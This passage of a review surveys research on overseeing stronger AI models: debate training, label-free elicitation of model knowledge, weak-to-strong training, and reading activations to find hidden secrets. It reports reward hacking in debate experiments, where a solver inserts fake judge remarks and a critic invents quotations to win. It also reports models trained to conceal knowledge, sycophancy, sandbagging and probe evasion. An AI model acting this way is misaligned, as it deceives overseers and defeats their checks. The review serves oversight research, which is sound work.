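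They then estimated how well debate would work with a gap of 400 points in general ability. Their calculation allowed trusted models to check progressively stronger ones in a chain, which succeeded only if every check did. Two checks that each succeeded 72% of the time, for example, would both succeed only 52% of the time. The best arrangement succeeded 51.7% of the time, and success rates were lower when the overseen models were stronger.

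Engels and colleagues got much lower figures, between 9% and 14%, for three other tests of oversight, such as spotting a hidden flaw in a program, than for debate. This comparison makes debate look better than it is, because a judge that guesses will win half the time if each debate question has two possible answers, as in the study by Kenton and colleagues that Engels and colleagues based their set-up on. The debaters also had no training in debate, so the flat line for debaters may not hold for models that have learned what persuades a particular judge.

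### Training models by debate

Irving and his colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most trials so far have used it only to help judges evaluate existing ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an early exception, in which models were trained to debate questions about long texts. Judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win, but training consultants to persuade a judge had no such benefit.

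The DeepMind study *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is a fuller test. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the rewards, and reward hacking means earning rewards by exploiting a judge's mistakes. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training. The model being trained played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. For example, if Alice won six votes, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used an answer key only to measure progress, except in one comparison where it replaced the judge.

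| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads only Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Bob's criticism closed 45% of the gap in accuracy between using the judge alone and using the answer key, a gain of only two percentage points. Bob's effect on the rest of training was more important. Without Bob, accuracy peaked and then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. Alice learned to add remarks to its solutions written as if by the judge or Bob. These remarks appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. With Bob, accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that keeps working if they train for too long.

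The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. This time, letting Alice reply to Bob helped, and her accuracy nearly matched what one criticism had achieved with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing may therefore not hold in training, at least when the judge can do little checking of its own.

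Bob also learned to exploit the judge. Facing the weakened judge, he routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters, which easily swayed the judge. A tool like the one Khan and colleagues used could have exposed the invented quotations. In early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms became very long, and he won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain subtle errors. Telling Bob to be an "Honest Broker" did not change what he eventually learned. The researchers think debate training will probably teach debaters to exploit the judge by default unless developers restrict them.

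They also ran an experiment that bears on whether a strong model can pass on what it knows. When they used the answer key to reward Bob for telling right solutions from wrong ones, he learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from, or too hard to change.

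The DeepMind team contrasts its results with a similar 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, who used easier mathematics problems. The team points out that the model could already solve most of these problems, and thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. As in the DeepMind study, debate training made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, which made exploitation of the judge worse. A solver can therefore improve while the judge's verdicts get worse. That may be acceptable if developers want only a better solver, but they could not use the same debates to decide whether a particular answer is right.

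In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated debate training with less compute by having a model write many solutions and criticisms, then selecting the ones that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's approval alone made them less accurate. Showing the judge a criticism of each solution corrected this, but selecting the most effective criticisms had no measurable further benefit. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy on programming and visual puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. The main tests used only 28 questions, so they could easily have missed a small benefit from a better critic. The result is nevertheless consistent with Elasky and colleagues' finding that one independent criticism provides most of the benefit. In both studies, the critic was not trained to beat the judge.

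### What an opponent can do about a missing fact

Debate addresses a reasoning gap, such as miscounting the full years between two known dates, because the critic finds the mistake and the judge can then easily check it. The experiments on code, logic and mathematics support this, provided that the critic is better than the judge and the judge does the checking.

When the judge lacks a fact, such as the station's opening date, the outcome depends on whether the debaters can quote a reliable source. If they can, competition between them makes the judge more likely to see the right passage. Otherwise, the judge has only their claims and any related facts it remembers. People might remember enough to do slightly better than guessing, but a small model might do worse than if it had not heard the debate.

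Debate therefore helps correct errors caused by the judge's lack of knowledge mainly when the fact is written in a source the judge can trust. None of these training studies used factual questions without such a source, so nobody has yet shown that debate can train a model to be truthful about facts its judge does not know and cannot look up.

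## Attempts to extract what the strong model itself knows

In a debate, the judge still has to decide which model to believe. When the strong model has a fact that the judge lacks, researchers can instead try to extract it from the model, an approach they call elicitation. Suppose a model's weights contain the station's true opening date, 14 May 1887, but the model answers 14 June because it learned in training to give the answer judges expected. A good elicitation method would recover the May date even if nobody involved had ever seen a timetable, but it couldn't recover a date that the weights didn't contain.

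Experimenters can score elicited answers against an answer key, but an overseer who needs elicitation has no key for the questions that matter. The overseer has to judge an elicitation method indirectly, for example by its record on other questions or the consistency of its answers.

### Looking for truth in a model's activations

While a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for truth in these numbers without any labelled examples. It relies on the fact that a claim and its denial cannot both be true. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, describe the steps:

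1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations at the last word.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". This should stop the method from simply detecting which word comes last.
4. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns activations into a probability of being true, to make the following loss as small as possible.

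loss = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + (the smaller of p_yes and p_no)²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second part penalises a probe that gives 50% to everything. If the question is whether the station opened on 14 May, a probe that gives 95% to "Yes" and 5% to "No" has a loss of 0.0025, and one that gives 50% to both has a loss of 0.25.

A probe that gives 5% to "Yes" and 95% to "No" also has a loss of 0.0025, so the loss does not show which end of the scale means "true". Researchers usually report whichever direction scores better against the answer key, which an overseer without the answers could not do.

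A deeper objection is that features other than truth can pass the same test, as Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in 2023. Suppose each question mentions what a character called Alice believes. Changing the answer from "Yes" to "No" changes whether it agrees with Alice, just as it changes whether it is true, so a probe that detects agreement with Alice can have as low a loss as one that detects truth. Even a rule that calls "Yes" true for every question that mentions a railway and "No" true for every other question would pass, because it always marks exactly one of the two answers true. Which rule the search finds depends on which stands out most in the activations.

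### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, added a stronger requirement. (Jiaxin Wen also led the earlier study of models that learned to mislead people.) In their method, internal coherence maximization, a model labels a large set of claims as true or false, and a search looks for the labels that fit together best according to the model itself. The score for a set of labels is

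score = α × (sum of the log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − number of contradictions

The weight α is usually between 20 and 50. The first part is high when the model can predict any label from the others, which suggests that the labels follow a single idea. The second part counts pairs of labels that cannot both be right, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked true.

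Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims. The first two are that lying is more harmless than honesty and that honesty is more harmless than lying. The other two compare cheating on software tests with writing correct code, again in both directions. The table shows the scores for three ways of labelling the claims, using invented probabilities and α = 50.

| Claims marked true | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictory pairs | Score |
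|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 90% | 0 | −21 |
| Honesty and cheating are more harmless | 20% | 0 | −322 |
| All four | 95% | 2 | −14 |

The sensible labels easily beat the mixed ones, because a model that has seen honesty marked as harmless will expect the same of correct code. But marking everything true scores best of all. Identical labels are easy to predict, and the penalty is small even though the formula counts each contradictory pair twice. The search therefore repairs contradictions directly instead of relying on the penalty:

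1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most likely in light of the existing ones.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try every consistent combination for that pair and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score improves. If the score falls, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
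5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

Step 4 lets the search escape a poor start. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being kept at the beginning and about a 2% chance after 1,000 steps. When Wen and colleagues made all the starting labels wrong, accuracy fell only moderately.

They then trained Llama models on the labels and compared the results with those from CCS and from training on other labels. The last column shows results from training on the correct labels, except for the comparison of replies, where the labels came from ordinary human annotators.

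| Task | CCS | Labels from GPT-4o | The model's own labels | Correct or human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 67.0% | 75.1% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 63.0% | 81.9% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the better of two replies | 53.0% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Telling which blogger is male | – | 77.0% | 79.7% | 80.5% |

The blog task most closely resembles the overseer's problem. Five people who tried it were right only 60% of the time, so their labels would have been poor training data, yet the model could do much better without human labels. Wen and colleagues were suspicious because the results were so close to those from training on the correct answers. They removed the answers from the data files and reran the search, and one of them repeated the work with separate code and a different model.

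The method also worked on a larger scale. Wen and colleagues had an early version of Claude 4 Sonnet label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. Another reward model graded both assistants, so the comparison depends on that model's accuracy.

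The other labels specify the question, but the facts come from the model's weights, so the method could work even for isolated facts. For example, 50 correctly labelled opening dates could establish that "true" means historically accurate, not merely plausible. The model could then judge the fifty-first using information in its weights.

The labels can be consistent with one another and still reflect the wrong criterion. Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes only poems that mention the sun, and asked a model to judge which of two poems was better. Its labels matched that preference no better than chance, because the model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun. The score might not have revealed this failure, since labels based on another idea of quality could also predict one another well.

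### Data that makes label-free methods fail

Canavan and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, argue that standard benchmarks overstate how well these methods work. They tested several methods on harder data, using two sizes of Llama 3.1. The methods included CCS and a method similar to Wen's search that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its own previous labels. They also tested a probe trained on known answers to easy questions about which of two numbers is larger.

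Methods for extracting a model's knowledge may detect a feature that is more prominent than truth. In one test, the model saw a right and a wrong solution to each mathematics problem, along with a remark attributing one of the two, chosen at random, to a professor. The remark lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense changed it by less than two.

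The methods failed in a more worrying way on real political statements. When instructed to judge whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. An overseer who didn't know the facts would have seen confident, consistent labels, with no sign that they measured political leaning.

Unbalanced data also caused problems. Canavan and colleagues had the methods rank sequences of computer commands by suspiciousness, and measured how often a malicious sequence ranked above a safe one. Random guessing would score 0.5. When at least 99% of the training examples were safe, no method that learned from those examples scored above 0.75. The probe trained on comparing numbers scored 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

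On mathematics, CCS performed well when every training example was wrong but significantly worse when every example was right. Overseers are more likely to face something like the second case, because most of a strong model's answers may be correct.

Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that are neither true nor false, using the opinions to imitate questions whose answers the model could not know. A good method would give confident scores to the mathematics and neutral scores to the opinions. They measured what share of the spread in each method's scores came from the mathematics, which would be close to 100% for a good method and 50% for one whose scores were equally confident on both. Every method scored below 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well. A method with this weakness could give a confident score to a claim about a station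 the model had never read about.

Combining several probes, or mixing label-free training with easy labelled questions, helped in some cases but not reliably. The set-up favoured the methods, because the researchers used answers to choose which layer to read and which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". But they did not test training the whole model on the labels, as Wen and colleagues did, and some of their data mixtures were artificial. They warn that in real use these methods could fail without anyone noticing, since users would have no answers to check against.

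### Training a strong model on weak labels

An overseer can also train a strong model on a weaker judge's labels and hope that it learns the intended task instead of the judge's mistakes. In 2023 a team at OpenAI, again led by Burns, called this weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a strong model on a weak model's labels and compared it with both the weak model and the same strong model trained on correct labels. If the weak model is right 60% of the time, the strong model trained on its labels 70%, and the one trained on correct labels 80%, the strong model has closed half the gap. In the best-known result, GPT-4 learned from a model of about GPT-2's ability and came close to GPT-3.5's performance on a range of language tasks.

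The strong student can outperform its weak teacher because it already understands the task fairly well. If the teacher's mistakes look random, the simplest pattern that fits most of the labels may be the correct one. But Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, point out that students copy some of their teachers' mistakes, and argue that students are most likely to learn the mistakes that follow a simple rule.

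Mistakes caused by ignorance often follow such a rule, as when a teacher who doesn't know the right date accepts every plausible one. A 2025 study by Wenkai Yang and colleagues, mentioned in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a related failure. Strong models behaved as intended on subjects the weak supervisor knew but remained misaligned on subjects it did not. An overseer who tested such a model only on familiar subjects would conclude that the training had worked.

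### Criticism that only points the way

Jin and colleagues ask the weak model only to suggest a direction for revision, such as checking a missing condition, rather than to label answers or choose between them. Someone who doesn't know the station's opening date could still tell a model to check whether the date it gave was the planned opening or the actual one. That might be enough for a model that has learned both dates to correct its answer.

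The strong model writes an answer, the weak model criticises it, and the strong model revises. The table shows how often the strong model was right on one attempt and how often at least one of its 16 attempts was right.

| Test | One attempt, no criticism | One attempt, with criticism | 16 attempts, no criticism | 16 attempts, with criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
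| Following instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

An overseer can't use most of the gain in the last two columns, because picking the right answer out of 16 requires knowing which one it is. With a single attempt, criticism added only 1.5 points in science and two correct answers out of 60 in mathematics.

The gain on instructions is larger, but the criticism may not explain all of it. Jin and colleagues did not report results for the strong model revising without criticism. In one comparison, they reused critiques that had led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Even with these, the model met the instructions in at least one of 16 attempts 88.0% of the time, so revising may have helped more than the criticism did. In science, the same kind of bad critique eliminated the gain.

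Their training method, on-policy critique distillation, is meant to make the improvement permanent. The same strong model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the criticism. Training moves the student's predictions towards the teacher's. Accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. In science it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after six rounds, then fell back to 39.3% by the tenth.

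This training used only critiques that were relevant and had led to a correct revised answer, so somebody had to know the correct answers. The experiment shows that a weak model's critiques can be useful for training once someone has used an answer key to remove the bad ones. An overseer who lacks the facts could not filter critiques this way, and would also need another way to decide when to stop training.

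### Describing the checker to the model

Harris and colleagues propose evaluation-conditioned training, which is designed for checkers that make mistakes. Each training example includes a description of how good its checker was. When the model is later used, it gets a description of a better checker than any it met in training, in the hope that it will behave as such a checker would want.

In one of their two small experiments, a model had to say whether a user's one-digit addition was right. When the sum was wrong, saying so earned 1 point, while agreeing earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the imaginary checker was. The label gave this suggestibility as a percentage from 33% to 100%. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, a value that had not appeared in training.

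| Training | Wrongly agreed with the user | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Labels shuffled at random | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

About half of the sums were wrong, so the model without labels seems to have agreed with nearly everything. Agreeing with a wrong sum earned as much reward on average as correcting it, so training gave the model no incentive to correct errors. The average for correct labels combines six runs that learned to respond strongly to the label and three that stayed sycophantic.

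The model had to generalize only slightly beyond its training, part of which already rewarded honesty. Whenever the label was below about 67%, correcting a wrong sum earned more than agreeing with it. Any model of this kind can also add one-digit numbers, so the experiment tests whether a label can elicit an easily accessible answer, not one that the model represents only weakly.

In the other experiment, each training text had a political slant and came with a description of it. When the researchers then asked for an unbiased text, the model gave even-handed responses 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without the descriptions. The original model had scored 82.0% before training on any slanted texts, so the descriptions prevented a little under half of the drop. A language model from the same family as the one that wrote the training texts graded the responses, and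 Harris and colleagues treat the results as only a rough guide.

An overseer could apply the method to a knowledge gap by labelling each verdict with how much the checker had read, then asking for answers that would satisfy a checker who had read everything. Harris and colleagues discuss the worry that a model might ignore a description of a checker that never existed. The model might also imagine a better-read person and report what that person would believe, as the human simulator does in Christiano and colleagues' vault example. This would help if the imagined person had read the timetable, but it would not reveal anything only the model knew.

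### Finding a secret inside a model

Researchers have some evidence that models hold facts they do not state, including Calderon and colleagues' work on recall. Harris and colleagues cite older studies, including one from 2022 in which models could estimate whether their own answers were right, and one from 2023 in which activations helped predict whether a statement was true even when the text was misleading.

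In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. Because the researchers had planted the secrets, they knew what a successful search should find. One model gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it, another followed instructions hidden in a simple code, and a third gave advice suited to a user of a particular gender while claiming not to know the user's gender. A smaller model, the auditor, then tried to guess the secret.

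The auditor's tools included the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a model into the words they most strongly predict at that point. When the third model refused to state the user's gender, the lens could show words such as "woman". Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into features that people or models can try to describe.

On ordinary requests, the auditor usually did better with these tools than with the model's reply alone. As a control, the researchers took the same readings from the original model, before it had learned any secret. These readings helped only with the coded instructions, which the original model could already partly read.

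Simpler tricks worked better when the auditor asked for the secret directly. The researchers began the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue. They also had the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training in secrecy might not apply. Both tricks succeeded more than 90% of the time for the coded instructions and the user's gender. They worked poorly for the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, but they did better when the researchers asked for it in another language.

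The tools that read activations did worse on direct questions because a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, in which case the activations may not contain it. An overseer looking for the station's opening date might learn more by reading the activations while the model works out how long the station was open, which requires the date.

Experiments with planted secrets can also overstate how well a method works. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models on little except the secret, which left unusually strong traces and made the tools look unrealistically effective at finding the secret word. They corrected this by mixing in unrelated conversations. But they still told the auditor what kind of secret to look for, whereas an overseer seldom knows in advance which fact a model is leaving out. When the secret was gender, the auditor had only two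 options.

### Translating activations into text

Lists of suggestive words are hard to interpret, so researchers at Anthropic have tried to get whole sentences instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to carry information about the original activation.

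Researchers can measure this closeness without an answer key, which is an advantage over methods that need labels. But it measures only how well the activation can be reconstructed from the text. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being accurate or readable, and a pair of models could in principle end up using phrases differently from how a human reader would understand them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

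They used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model represented a situation as a test without saying so. They checked these findings with other techniques. When the correct answers aren't known, agreement between methods that work differently is some of the best evidence available, although the methods might all pick up the same misleading feature.

The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so overseers may learn less from what a model writes. Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain networks completely to safety work expected to produce results within 18 months, according to Lindsey. The company now runs monitors on its models that are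 based on translation into text, but the team does not consider translation reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

Most of these monitors look for what a model is doing, and what it knows about the world may be harder to read. For instance, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating for reward. Researchers can produce many examples of cheating to train a probe on, but they have no similar supply of examples for facts that people don't know. Also, a probe that accurately read a model's belief about the station would return June if the model believed that, whether or not it was correct.

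Sometimes asking the model is enough. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude judge each conversation for misuse right after it replies. Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Anthropic could calculate these figures because it had a stronger classifier to compare against, which an overseer of the most knowledgeable model available would not have.

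### Questions that a program can settle

The research organisation Transluce plans to ask about a model's behaviour instead of its beliefs, because there is no answer key for beliefs. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an assistant to predict the results of a huge number of experiments on the model under study. Each experiment is a short program that changes something about the model or its input and measures the result, so anyone can check a prediction by running the program.

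One example concerns sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test. The program generates 20 tasks, gives each to the model with and without a notice that it is a safety evaluation, and has a judge rate the replies from 0 to 10. If the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the notice, the program reports sandbagging. The assistant's job is to find kinds of tasks where this happens.

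Steinhardt argues that training data of this kind can never be wrong, because the program's output is whatever the program returns. That is true, but the interpretation of the output may still be wrong. The judge in the example is a language model, and if it lacks the knowledge to tell a good reply from a deliberately weakened one, the program will find no drop. For the station, a program could provide a useful warning by showing that the model answers May to one user and June to another, but it could not show which month is right. The project was still a plan when Transluce published it in July 2026, so there were no results to assess.

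### If the model is hiding what it knows

Apart from the models that Cywiński and colleagues trained to keep secrets, most models in these experiments had no reason to hide what they knew. A model that tried to hide a fact from its overseers would affect each method differently.

Wen's search relies on the model's own predictions, so a model could give high probability to a false but coherent set of labels. Wen and colleagues mostly used models that had not yet been trained to act as assistants, which probably makes such deliberate interference less likely. Canavan and colleagues excluded scheming models from their tests. In weak-to-strong training, a concealing model could learn the intended task wherever the teacher is well informed and behave differently elsewhere, and the labels would not reveal this. A weak critic can suggest that a model reconsider a date, but a model that is withholding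 the correct date can ignore the suggestion or give another wrong one.

Reading activations is more likely to work, because a model usually has to represent a fact in order to act on it. The secret-keeping models are a partial exception, since they could refuse without using the secret. Training could also make this method less reliable. If developers penalised a model whenever a probe detected a lie, the model might become honest, or it might come to represent the same fact in a form the probe could not read. The probe would stop detecting lies in either case, so the overseer could not use it to determine which had happened.

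Overseers can partly test for concealment by training a model to hide facts they already know, then counting how many of these planted secrets an extraction method recovers. If the method recovers all of 100 randomly chosen secrets, they can be 95% confident that it would miss fewer than about 3% of secrets planted in the same way. This figure does not carry over to facts that the model learned to hide on its own, which it may store differently and hide more thoroughly.
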